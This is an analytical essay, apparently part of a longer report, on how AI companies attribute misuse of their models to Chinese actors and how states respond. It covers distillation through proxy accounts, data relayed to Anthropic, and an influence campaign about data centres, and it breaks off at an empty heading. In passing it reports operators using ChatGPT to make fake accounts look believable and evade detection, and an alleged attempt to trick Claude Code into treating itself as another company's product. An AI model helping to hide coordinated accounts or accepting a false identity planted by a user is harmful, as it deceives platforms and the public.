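Because of the relaying, Anthropic held information that its owners would never have given to an American company. One user, whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had submitted surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise had revealed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies. Through DeepSeek, Anthropic received plans for a Chinese technology company's main AI programme, details of a police system that compared people's movements with police records, and working credentials for a Russian government database connected with the Ministry of Defence.

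Anthropic did not ask for this material, and its investigators had to read some of it to discover that Moonshot and DeepSeek were relaying requests. But Anthropic cannot rely on consent, because the people who wrote the requests did not know it was involved, and the person on the cameras had not accepted anyone's terms.

The login credentials are the simplest case. Anthropic should tell the owners so they can change the credentials, and should never try them itself, because logging in to someone else's system without permission is hacking even if the password arrived by accident. Anthropic has not said whether it warned the Chinese companies. Warning the Russian ministry would be much less attractive, since Russia is at war with Ukraine, which the United States has supported. A company could reasonably decline to help a hostile military protect its database and still refuse to use the credentials.

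Personal information needs a different rule. Investigators can keep the few exchanges that prove the relaying and delete names, faces and movements that add nothing to the proof. European law generally requires an organisation that obtains personal data indirectly to inform the people concerned, unless an exception applies, for example because this would take disproportionate effort. This could matter in the Xiaomi case because the replayed conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages, and many came through services popular in Europe and America. Anthropic said it had no indication that Americans' data was included, but did not say the same about Europeans' data.

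The hardest decision is whether to give military and police information to the US government. Anthropic did not say whether the intelligence it shared with authorities included the material from Chengdu or the Russian credentials. An American company may feel obliged to help, particularly if the information shows that someone's life is in danger. But if it searches relayed conversations for anything that might interest American intelligence, it is collecting foreign intelligence, and users in other countries would have good reason to avoid it. A narrower policy would be to pass on evidence of a specific and serious danger and leave the rest unread.

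Anthropic seems to regard such disclosures partly as an asset. In the biology chapter of the same report, it wrote that AI companies will continue to gain a view of threats that even governments lack, and that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets with defensive value. This creates a second conflict of interest. Anthropic wants to stop the relaying, which helps its competitors, but it learns more the longer the relaying continues, and officials who value the information might prefer that Anthropic wait. Anthropic said it disrupted the campaigns but did not say how long it watched the relayed conversations first.

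Publication was a separate choice, and Anthropic included more detail than it needed. It named Chengdu and described some of the places the cameras covered, including a particular state-owned electronics group. The user's superiors might be able to identify him from these details, and outside readers cannot use them to check the claim. Anthropic could have made the same point with less risk by writing only that a user with apparent military links had submitted surveillance data about one person.

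### OpenAI and the data centre posts

OpenAI had a different conflict of interest in its June 2026 report. The Chinese operators in the report campaigned against something OpenAI needs, although they were not competing with the company. Some of the accounts OpenAI investigated had also attacked it by name.

AI data centres use a lot of electricity, and many Americans worry that they will raise household bills. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had been used to write comments and draw comic strips about this worry. Many of these were about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand is high. The people running the accounts argued that data centres push up the auction price and that families end up paying. They based some of this material on a real regional newspaper's reporting and posted it on X beside links to real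 news stories.

There is good evidence that these posts were deceptive. According to OpenAI, the operators wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, reached ChatGPT through VPNs and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They also used ChatGPT to edit work reports about how to build believable accounts and keep platforms from noticing the coordination. OpenAI published examples of the posts and some of the hashtags, such as #capacityauction, so outsiders could look for the same material. An opponent of data centres would have little reason to dispute any of this.

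OpenAI's evidence about the employer is thinner. It thought the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments, but it did not name the company or say which documents pointed to provincial clients. The group's other work makes a government client more plausible. The operators also asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a well-known Chinese dissident, which it refused to write, and they tried to harass other Chinese political commentators. A private company would have little commercial reason to pay for that. The evidence fits a contractor for local officials better than a campaign that China's leaders planned against American AI.

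The second group of accounts in the report criticised American tariffs and technology policy. One user in the group called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for masses of accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI thought the language of the prompts fitted people connected with China's public security system, but could not identify their institution.

OpenAI connected this group with accounts on X that claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. It had much less evidence for this link, because none of those accounts appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so it relied on their public behaviour. The accounts shared and promoted posts from the tariff campaign, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same post within hours. Those accounts were new and had few or no followers, and X seems to have suspended them all independently. This is reasonable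 evidence of one network, and OpenAI described the connection only as likely.

OpenAI was more definite about the accusation, which it called "entirely false". That is probably correct, since invented stories from fake people are weak evidence of a data breach. But showing that the accounts were fake does not rule out a breach. In this part of the report, OpenAI investigated a campaign against itself and judged whether the campaign's claims were true, without giving readers any evidence about its own security.

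### A small campaign with a large subject

OpenAI itself reported that hardly anyone noticed these campaigns, and it put the tariff campaign in Category 1 on the Breakout Scale. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) repeated that neither campaign appeared to have been effective. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* added that the operation "achieved basically nothing".

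The sceptics and OpenAI therefore agreed on the facts but not on whether they justified a separate report and a livestream. To explain why the campaigns mattered, OpenAI compared them with an earlier network that had attacked mining companies in Australia, Canada and the United States when they planned to produce rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had found that network. Their work provides evidence from outside the AI industry that Chinese operators attack foreign companies in industries that matter to Beijing.

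The comparison supports OpenAI's account of the motive, but it has no bearing on the size of the 2026 campaign. OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts or posts about data centres. Even rough totals would have let readers compare the campaign with the genuine debate, which it almost certainly did not affect.

OpenAI's wording was more political than its evidence. In the introduction, it described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth, and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". This language doesn't help readers identify fake accounts, but it does support the argument that building data centres is patriotic, which is also OpenAI's commercial position.

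Real people oppose data centres near their homes, and a company that wants to build one could now suggest that its critics are repeating Chinese propaganda. That would be unfair even if some of their arguments appear in the fake posts, because who repeats an argument doesn't affect whether it is right. OpenAI did not claim that the argument about electricity prices was wrong. To its credit, it called the debate legitimate and wrote that the operators had exploited existing concerns.

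Some politicians made the same distinction. Madhyamam quoted John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, as saying that there were "legitimate questions about data centres" and that Americans deserved answers. He also accused the party of working to divide Americans. The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates* reports that Moolenaar cited English-language articles in Chinese state media as overt attempts to do this over data centres. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that technology companies needed to do more to address affected communities' concerns, although he also considered it critical to stay ahead of China in AI.

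A foreign campaign and a domestic grievance can exist at the same time. If companies use the campaign as a reason to ignore the grievance, they will help the campaign's operators more than the posts did.

### Whether silence would be worse

The best defence of both companies is that nobody else could have made these findings. On X, the posts about electricity prices looked like complaints from American households, and only OpenAI could see the Chinese instructions behind them. Customers of Kimi and DeepSeek could not see where their requests went. A rule against companies publishing any finding that benefits them would protect anyone who attacked an AI company, and the people whose data the labs relayed would get no warning.

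A company can also gain by staying silent. Anthropic admitted that one competitor had obtained over 151 million responses in three months, and OpenAI admitted that operators had used its own product against it. Both companies had reasons to hide these facts, so disclosing them counts in their favour.

But this argument supports publishing the findings, not everything the companies published with them. Anthropic could have described the February campaigns in one document and argued for export controls in another. Readers who disagree with Anthropic about export controls could then have weighed the evidence separately. OpenAI could have put the data centre case in one of its broad collections, next to larger operations. Either company could also have stated plainly what it stood to gain, as Klein did in his interview.

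A company can also protect itself by deciding in advance which cases deserve a report. It might publish every operation that reaches at least Category 2, and smaller ones only if they use a new method. The data centre posts would not have qualified by their reach. The same operators might still have qualified for a report because OpenAI thought another of their tactics was new. They had posed as Chinese immigrants and urged a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the United States, to criticise his new country. A report that led with this would have helped other platforms recognise the tactic, but it would have attracted much less attention in Washington.

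The most convincing sign that a company selects its findings fairly would be publishing one that hurts its own position. OpenAI could report a covert campaign in favour of data centres if it discovered one, and Anthropic could name an American lab that had distilled Claude. It may be that neither has found such a case, but a company that has looked for one can say that it looked.

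## How states respond to a company's accusation

When a company publicly accuses a foreign actor, the company's own government can adopt the finding, ignore it or use it to justify measures it already wanted. The accused government can deny the accusation, retaliate or quietly check whether it is true.

### What a public accusation is for

When governments publicly blame other states for hacking, they may hope to deter the next attack, warn possible victims, make the case for sanctions or persuade allies to respond together. A warning can work without naming anyone, as long as defenders learn what to look for, but deterrence works only if the accused expects a penalty.

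In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets examine how a government decides whether to attribute an attack publicly. They argue that it has to understand the operation and the people behind it, and also weigh its relations with the accused state, its allies' positions and the law. They conclude that more public attribution is not always better, and recommend that governments pursue a consistent goal and judge the possible bad effects case by case.

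A company has no embassy or trade talks to protect, so it can publish an accusation even when the timing is very awkward for its own government. It can close accounts, sue and improve its defences, but it cannot impose sanctions or bring criminal charges. Beyond what it can do itself, it can deter foreign operators only if they expect a government to act on its findings.

A company's accusation can be useful to its own government. When Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the GTG-1002 hacking campaign in November 2025, American officials could let the accusation stand without endorsing it or revealing what they knew. Anthropic would have been responsible for the mistake if the accusation had turned out to be wrong.

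### What international law requires

International law requires very little of a state before it publicly accuses another. Kristen Eichensehr, an American law professor, argues in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that the law should require the accusing state to include enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. She criticises the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands for resisting such a legal standard.

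The law is stricter about retaliation. A state that suffers an unlawful act may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful themselves. The main rules come from articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001:

1. The other state must have broken an international obligation.
2. The conduct must count as that state's own, for example because its agencies carried it out or because a private group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.
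3. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply. It must usually also announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate.
4. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury.

A state that gets the facts wrong acts at its own risk, because countermeasures against an innocent state are unlawful.

None of this applies to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats. Most export controls and blacklists are also retorsion, unless they break a trade agreement. A state does not have to prove anything before using these measures.

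Distillation does not fit the rules on countermeasures well. Even if a private Chinese lab broke Anthropic's terms on an enormous scale, it is hard to say which international obligation China broke. Officials in Beijing may have known, but that alone would not make the lab's conduct attributable to the state. The United States would therefore have a weak case for countermeasures, but it does not need one to restrict exports. Washington has almost no legal incentive to publish its evidence.

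### How Washington took up the findings

The White House adopted the AI companies' complaint on April 23, 2026. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the government had information about deliberate campaigns, mainly based in China, to distil American models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese firms earlier that year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

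That wording does not identify the source, because "information" could mean an intercepted message or an email from Anthropic. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios as describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Anthropic had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts two months earlier, so he may have been restating its evidence. He also added the administration's own complaint that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

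In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and said the United States had intelligence to show it, The News International reported. But he presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train Kimi K3, according to Chow. The administration also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Anthropic's logs could hardly have shown that, so at least the chip accusation probably came from another source. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, then called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property", Shen reported. His support gave the accusation more diplomatic weight but added no verifiable facts.

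The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8, two days before Anthropic's threat report. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

No single AI company could have seen all that traffic, so the agencies must have combined several companies' reports, used their own intelligence, or both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to work together against distillation, according to a Bloomberg report that Chen and Zhang cite, so the three companies could have given the agencies much of the combined information.

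The agencies added details that Anthropic had not published. They accused StepFun, which was not on Anthropic's list. They described software that switched to another route when an American company blocked one, and wrote that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies listed the models and skills that the companies had allegedly copied, but did not explain how they had linked the requests to either company.

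Some of the lists contain mistakes that are evident from public release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The dozen include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the stated period and too late to have helped train R1, which was released in January 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have given the wrong dates for distillation that did happen. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt, so using it required no deception.

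These errors suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully before three agencies put their names to them, though they do not clear either company. The errors also support Eichensehr's case for evidence that others can check. Outsiders could find the mistakes because model names and dates are public, but they had no similar way to test the rest.

Intelligence agencies could have helped most with the Chinese government's role, which an AI company cannot see from its logs. They wrote only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". On ODNI's scale, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and the agencies gave no reason for choosing it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the alleged practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. Encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness, but it is still less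 than the instructions or control that would make the labs' conduct attributable to China.

The agencies also advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied answers are less useful. This may work well against a real distiller, but a customer the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers and might never find out why. A company that follows this advice should require strong evidence before altering responses, and should not alter answers about medicine or safety, where a subtle error could hurt someone.

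### The sanctions and their stated reasons

The US government took or considered several measures against Chinese AI companies in 2026. Two involved the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters need a licence to send controlled technology to a company on the list.

| When | Measure | Reason or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | The Defense Department adds Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies | Alleged ties with the Chinese military |
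| Mid-June | The administration holds back Entity List entries for DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms | To avoid friction with Beijing |
| November 19 | A Commerce Department rule requires licences for some uses of advanced US chips in overseas data centres | To limit Chinese companies' access to computing power |
| November 24 | The Commerce Department adds an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed International to the Entity List | Suspected diversion of AI chips to China |

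The dates and reasons mostly suggest that these measures did not result from Anthropic's accusations, even though Alibaba appears twice. Frontado (2026), in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*, reported the military listing on June 9, the day before Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. According to ChinaTechNews (2026), the letter mentioned the listing.

The November blacklisting has even earlier origins. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes an investigation into Megaspeed that began in 2024, well before Anthropic accused anyone of distillation. Anthropic's findings may have made officials keener to act against Alibaba, but they gave chip diversion as the reason.

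DeepSeek's case shows that governments weigh much besides evidence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration did not go ahead. This is the kind of trade-off Egloff and Smeets describe. The absence of a sanction is therefore weak evidence of whether officials believe an accusation.

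When a company and its government cite each other, readers can easily count the same evidence twice. Anthropic's February findings probably contributed to the April memo. In June, Anthropic argued that Alibaba had continued after the memo, which made Alibaba's conduct look like defiance of the White House. By September, the government and Anthropic were publishing overlapping lists two days apart. Readers could evaluate both lists more easily if each stated which facts came from the other.

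Congress may connect findings and penalties more directly. In June, the Senate was considering a proposal to blacklist Chinese firms found to have illegally accessed American AI technology to build rival products, and members of the House were discussing similar proposals. If an AI company's word were enough for a finding, the company could start a process that shuts its competitors out of American technology. A fairer law would require an agency to reach its own conclusion, state the evidence it relied on and let the accused company reply before the penalty takes effect.

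### Whether naming the labs changed their behaviour

There is little evidence so far that a company can deter distillation by naming those responsible. Anthropic first accused DeepSeek and Moonshot in February. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot's exchanges with Claude in the summer were almost seven times its February total, and DeepSeek's were about 80 times its February total, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Alibaba's campaign continued through July, after newspapers had reported the accusation against it.

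Better technical defences may have done more. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Zhipu (also called Z.AI) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

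This is also modest evidence that the accusations are true. A safeguard against copying can delay a model only if its developer relies on copied answers, so a loyal Zhipu employee would have had little reason to invent this excuse. However, the source was anonymous, and delays in AI projects usually have several causes.

The new chip rule will make the effects harder to separate. The same source thought the rule could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. If Chinese models fall behind next year, Anthropic may credit its safeguards and the Commerce Department may credit its rule, and the release dates alone won't be enough to tell which is right.

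### How Beijing answered

In November 2025, China's foreign ministry responded to the GTG-1002 report by saying that Anthropic had made accusations without evidence and that the Chinese government opposed hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025). The complaint about evidence had some merit, because Anthropic's full report gave no reason for blaming the Chinese state. That the ministry answered at all is also notable, because Anthropic spoke only for itself but received the kind of reply that one government gives another.

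In April, the day after the White House memo, the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun called the allegations groundless and said they were deliberate attacks on the progress of China's AI industry.

When Anthropic's claim about Alibaba became public in June, state media criticized Anthropic's own conduct. Chen and Zhang, writing in the Global Times, noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had used their books without permission. They also quoted Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, as calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". This is a fair point about hypocrisy, and many Western authors would agree with it, but it has no bearing on whether Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

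In September, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that she had not read the specific reports and urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). A denial is not evidence either way if a government would issue it whether or not the accusation was true. Officials' objections are more useful when they dispute a particular fact, such as a date or the ownership of a company, because someone can check it.

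In its reply the same day, the commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, Chen and Li reported. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures, and it probably used the word in its everyday sense, which also covers lawful trade restrictions. It is debatable whether the United States has met the ministry's condition. The November measures hurt Chinese AI companies, but American officials justified them by referring to chips. Beijing can accept that explanation if it wants to avoid a quarrel, or call it a pretext too if it wants to retaliate.

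### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

One Chinese response was an investigation that the government did not announce. On September 22, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, based on people with knowledge of the matter, that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agency licenses AI services, controls the transfer of data abroad and can order companies to withdraw products without going to court.

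The Chinese regulator summoned all seven companies named in Anthropic's report but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). The regulator had not decided on any penalty. Officials reportedly feared that military, police and company data had reached the Americans in breach of Chinese data security rules. Russia's state news agency Sputnik told Chinese readers that the regulator's staff had visited the two companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was.

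Sputnik was repeating Western reports, so its article does not corroborate them. The article also shows that a government's outlets can report a finding selectively, since it covers the danger to Chinese secrets but does not mention the Russian government credentials that Anthropic said it had also received.

The inquiry is consistent with China's public position that distillation is a normal technique. A government can reject an accusation in public and still want to know whether the part that threatens its own secrets is true. The regulator was reportedly investigating whether two companies had sent Chinese users' data to an American firm, not whether they had used distillation. This explains why Alibaba, which accounts for most of the exchanges Anthropic counted, was not the focus.

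If the reports are accurate, the inquiry shows that Chinese officials thought the claim plausible enough to investigate, but not that the claim is true. A careful regulator would look into an alleged leak of military data even if it considered the leak unlikely. The selection of DeepSeek and Moonshot is not independent evidence either, since the regulator reportedly based it on the examples in Anthropic's report.

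The outcome of the inquiry could be much more informative than the news that it had opened. Suppose a reader starts out 80 percent sure that the companies passed customers' requests to Claude, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the regulator would open an inquiry in 90 percent of cases where such a claim was true and 60 percent where it was false. News of the inquiry would then raise the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 percent. If the regulator would eventually punish the companies in 40 percent of true cases and only 4 percent of false ones, a penalty would raise the original 4 to 1 odds to 40 to 1, or 98 percent. The absence of a penalty would lower them only to 2.5 to 1, or 71 percent.

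These figures are invented, but the imbalance is probably real. Beijing has good reasons to protect two of its most admired AI companies, so it would be unlikely to punish them publicly over an American company's false claim. If the claim were true, it might settle the matter in private. The regulator's reasons would matter as well as its decision, since it could fine a company for poor record-keeping without finding that any data had reached Anthropic.

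The inquiry also increases the risk to the user whose Chengdu surveillance data Anthropic had described, because a regulator with access to Moonshot's records might be able to identify him. If Anthropic publishes similar cases, it should assume that the accused government will search for the users.

### The fall in Alibaba's shares

Alibaba's shares fell 4.8 percent in Hong Kong after the accusation became public in late June, according to ChinaTechNews, but the accusation may not have caused all of the fall. To estimate its effect, an analyst would compare the fall with how the shares would normally have moved that day. If similar technology shares had fallen 2 percent, for example, and Alibaba usually moved in line with them, about 2.8 percentage points would be left to explain, and other news about the company could account for some of that.

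Even if the accusation caused Alibaba's share price to fall, that would not show that investors believed it. They might have thought it was false and sold anyway because they expected the US government to punish Alibaba.

A company whose accusation can move a competitor's share price has to handle the information carefully before publishing it. Anthropic wrote its letter on June 10, and Reuters reported it about two weeks later. In the meantime, people at Anthropic, in the Senate and in the White House may have known about the accusation when Alibaba's shareholders did not. An AI company should forbid staff who know about a coming accusation from trading the accused company's shares, and should publish the accusation soon after disclosing it privately. Publishing outside trading hours would also give investors time to read the evidence before they react.

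### When an accusation is wrong or comes too early

The distillation dispute shows how an accusation can grow more serious without much new public evidence. In February, Anthropic accused three companies. By April, the White House was describing coordinated campaigns based mainly in China. In July, a senior diplomat called one company's conduct a heist, and in September, three agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware. China then threatened to retaliate if the United States acted. Most of the original accusations may well be right, but if an important one had been wrong, each official who repeated it would have made it harder to withdraw.

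The timing of a report can also cause diplomatic problems. The April memo came shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing, where Axios reported he was expected to seek economic concessions. The White House could at least weigh the memo against the trip, but an AI company that publishes on its own schedule may not know what diplomacy it is interrupting. It can reduce this risk by telling its government a few days ahead, as long as it makes clear that it is giving notice, not asking permission. Otherwise officials could delay reports about friendly states and rush out those about rivals.

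A company's accusation against a state is most dangerous when the attack is still doing damage, such as an intrusion into a power grid. Officials may have only hours to decide how to respond, and a confident public accusation could push them towards retaliation before their own agencies have checked it. A third party might also plant evidence to start a quarrel between two governments. Defenders can usually block an attack without knowing who sent it, so in such a case the company should warn the victims and publish the technical details at once, but leave out the state's name until it has ruled out the main alternatives.

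A company can also give the accused a chance to reply before publication. This would be foolish during an operation because it would alert the operators, but it does much less harm once the company has banned their accounts and saved the evidence. A lab such as Moonshot could be asked whether it owned a particular server or employed a particular contractor. Its answer might be a lie, but a specific answer would give investigators something to check, and the company might catch a mistake before making it public.

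If an accusation turns out to contain a mistake, a correction on the company's website won't be enough, because officials may already have used the claim in memos, speeches and sanctions. The company should send the correction to every agency and legislator who received the original, and ask them to correct their own statements. Anthropic could start by explaining to the two senators why its June and September figures for Alibaba differ, since they may still be relying on the June figure.

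## Who could check a company's attribution

A company can correct a mistaken accusation only if someone discovers the mistake. Its own investigators have already committed themselves to the conclusion, and outsiders rarely have the evidence. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, examined 82 suspected state cyber incidents from 2016 to early 2018. Only private organisations, including news media, made public accusations in 48 of them, only governments did in 15, both did in 7, and nobody did in 12.

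### The possible checkers

| Checker | What it can see | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI company | The same actor's use of its own models | It competes with the accuser or has the same rivals |
| Cloud or security firm | Victims' computers and attackers' servers | It sells protection and may do business with the accuser |
| Government | Intercepted messages, informants and records it can demand | It has political reasons to blame some states and spare others |
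| Academic researcher | Public traces and whatever a victim or company provides | It depends on others for access and money |
| Journalist | People named in a report, company registers and leaks | Dramatic stories attract readers, and sources have motives |
| Auditor | The company's internal records | The company pays and may limit the questions |
| Court | Evidence it orders either side to produce | It is slow and needs a defendant who appears |

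Other AI companies are best placed to confirm that several accounts belong to one actor, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it recognised a former user in one of Anthropic's reports. But they are no more able to learn who paid for the work than the company that made the accusation.

Security firms sometimes challenge one another's attributions. After Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit of hacking in 2013, Jeffrey Carr, who ran another security company, argued that it had not properly ruled out other culprits, according to *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study by the American research institute RAND. But firms can have national loyalties. Critics accused the Russian company Kaspersky of overlooking suspected Russian attacks. FireEye, which bought Mandiant, had received money from the CIA's investment fund, and its chief executive had reservations about exposing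 US-backed operations.

Governments have the best sources but often keep the evidence secret. When American officials blamed Russia in October 2016 for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's computers, they gave no evidence in their joint statement, and technical experts widely criticised the report that followed. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the 2015 attack on the country's power grid before the energy ministry had set up a commission to investigate. Later investigations supported the accusation, but readers could not have known this at the time.

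Journalists and researchers are most useful as checks when a company publishes something they can trace. OpenAI had named the Burke Institute, so Fortune could question people the institute had listed as experts. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, the investigative group Bellingcat used public material to make the official Dutch-led findings more precise. Florian Egloff argues in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* that universities should help correct the skewed picture of cyber conflict that public accusations give.

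Courts could test an accusation most thoroughly, but accusations seldom reach trial. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers, including Wang Dong, whom Mandiant had already linked to the alias "UglyGorilla". The charges supported Mandiant's work, but they came from a grand jury, not a trial. Grindal and colleagues point out that grand juries meet in private and the accused cannot present a defence. A civil case might be a better test because a judge could order both sides to produce their records. For example, Anthropic could sue a Chinese lab for breach of contract, or a lab could sue Anthropic for defamation.

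### What Microsoft's evidence added

The hotel Wi-Fi attacks of 2026 are a good test of what a second investigator can confirm. The security firm ReliaQuest described them on July 23 without naming an attacker (CyberInsider, *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers*). Eight days later, Microsoft (2026) blamed Storm-2945, a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic published its own account on September 10, calling the attackers GTG-20006.

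Microsoft could examine the malware that reached victims, while Anthropic could see the operators building their tools with Claude. Both described attackers who redirected hotel guests' traffic, showed them fake update messages and abused a genuine Microsoft sign-in process. The most persuasive match is a small detail in the naming. Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and was controlled through a panel called "CloudSync Console", and Anthropic listed "CloudSyncSvc" among the group's malware. Unrelated groups might use the same method but would be less likely to choose such similar false names.

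Each company also filled a gap in the other's account. Microsoft suspected that AI had helped write one program because its comments were unusually full and consistent, and Anthropic could observe the group using AI to build its tools. Microsoft did not know how the attackers had entered the Wi-Fi networks, but it suspected a shared service because of similarities between the affected venues. Anthropic later reported that the group had used compromised administrator credentials at at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi.

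All this makes it very likely that the two companies saw the same operation, but it is weaker evidence of who the attackers were. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks*, published in April 2026, had described a similar method used by Forest Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian military. Western governments link Midnight Blizzard to a different organisation, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, so an investigator who relied on the method alone could have named the wrong agency.

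Microsoft acknowledged the similarity and explained why it still chose Midnight Blizzard. The attackers phished, copied email, approached people through messaging apps and selected victims in ways that resembled that group's earlier campaigns. Microsoft described these overlaps only in general terms, so readers cannot test most of them. It relied on the American and British governments for the link to the intelligence service.

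Timo Steffens, a specialist in attribution, calls this a shortcut in the Internet Governance Project's *Workshop synopsis building transnational attribution day 1* (2020). He explains that investigators often assign a new attack to a known group and then adopt the country already linked to that group, without looking for new evidence of the country. This saves work and is probably right in the hotel case, but any error in the original attribution would carry over to every later one.

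Microsoft and Anthropic were not fully independent of each other either. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on its investigation. Anthropic then wrote that its own attribution was consistent with "public reporting". If that reporting included Microsoft's, and Anthropic's evidence had helped Microsoft reach its conclusion, Anthropic was partly citing its own evidence as support.

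Suppose, for illustration, that each company would wrongly name Midnight Blizzard in 10 percent of the cases where another group was responsible. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly name it in only 1 percent of those cases. If one adopted the other's conclusion, the figure would still be 10 percent. The real case probably lies between these two. The companies could have helped readers by saying what evidence they had exchanged.

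### Proposals for an independent body

Microsoft suggested an international attribution body in 2016. CyberScoop reported that the body would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and that government and company experts would decide by consensus. According to Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments*, the company expected governments might be reluctant to give such a body power. A later Microsoft paper, *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, instead proposed a non-governmental organisation that could consult government experts without giving them a veto over its findings.

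Microsoft also paid for RAND's study. Davis and colleagues proposed a "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium" of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. It would work as follows:

1. A victim asks for an investigation and gives the consortium access to its network.
2. The members decide whether to accept the case. A minority could be enough, as at the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices can agree to hear one.
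3. A small team, often fewer than ten people, examines the evidence. Members analyse it separately, and others challenge the first findings.
4. The members try to agree, record any dissent, and publish the evidence with a confidence level.

Davis and colleagues excluded governments from membership in the consortium. They reasoned that states keep evidence secret, make accusations for political purposes and would steer the consortium away from their own operations. Governments could still volunteer information, and the consortium could say when it could not reach a conclusion without them.

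Ronald Deibert of the University of Toronto proposed a network of universities. *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace* (Droz and Stauffacher, 2018) expanded the idea to include companies, civil society and governments. Members would investigate separately and then review one another's work, and other members should be able to replicate every published analysis.

At a workshop in Switzerland in 2019, academics and companies discussed a smaller experiment. They would choose one incident, spend up to 12 months establishing the facts, and leave any accusation to others. The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech welcomed the peer review in *Just the facts building an independent attribution institution* (2019), but objected that governments and companies could still select the facts that suited them. It wanted the network to issue joint conclusions as well.

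### Why none became an authority

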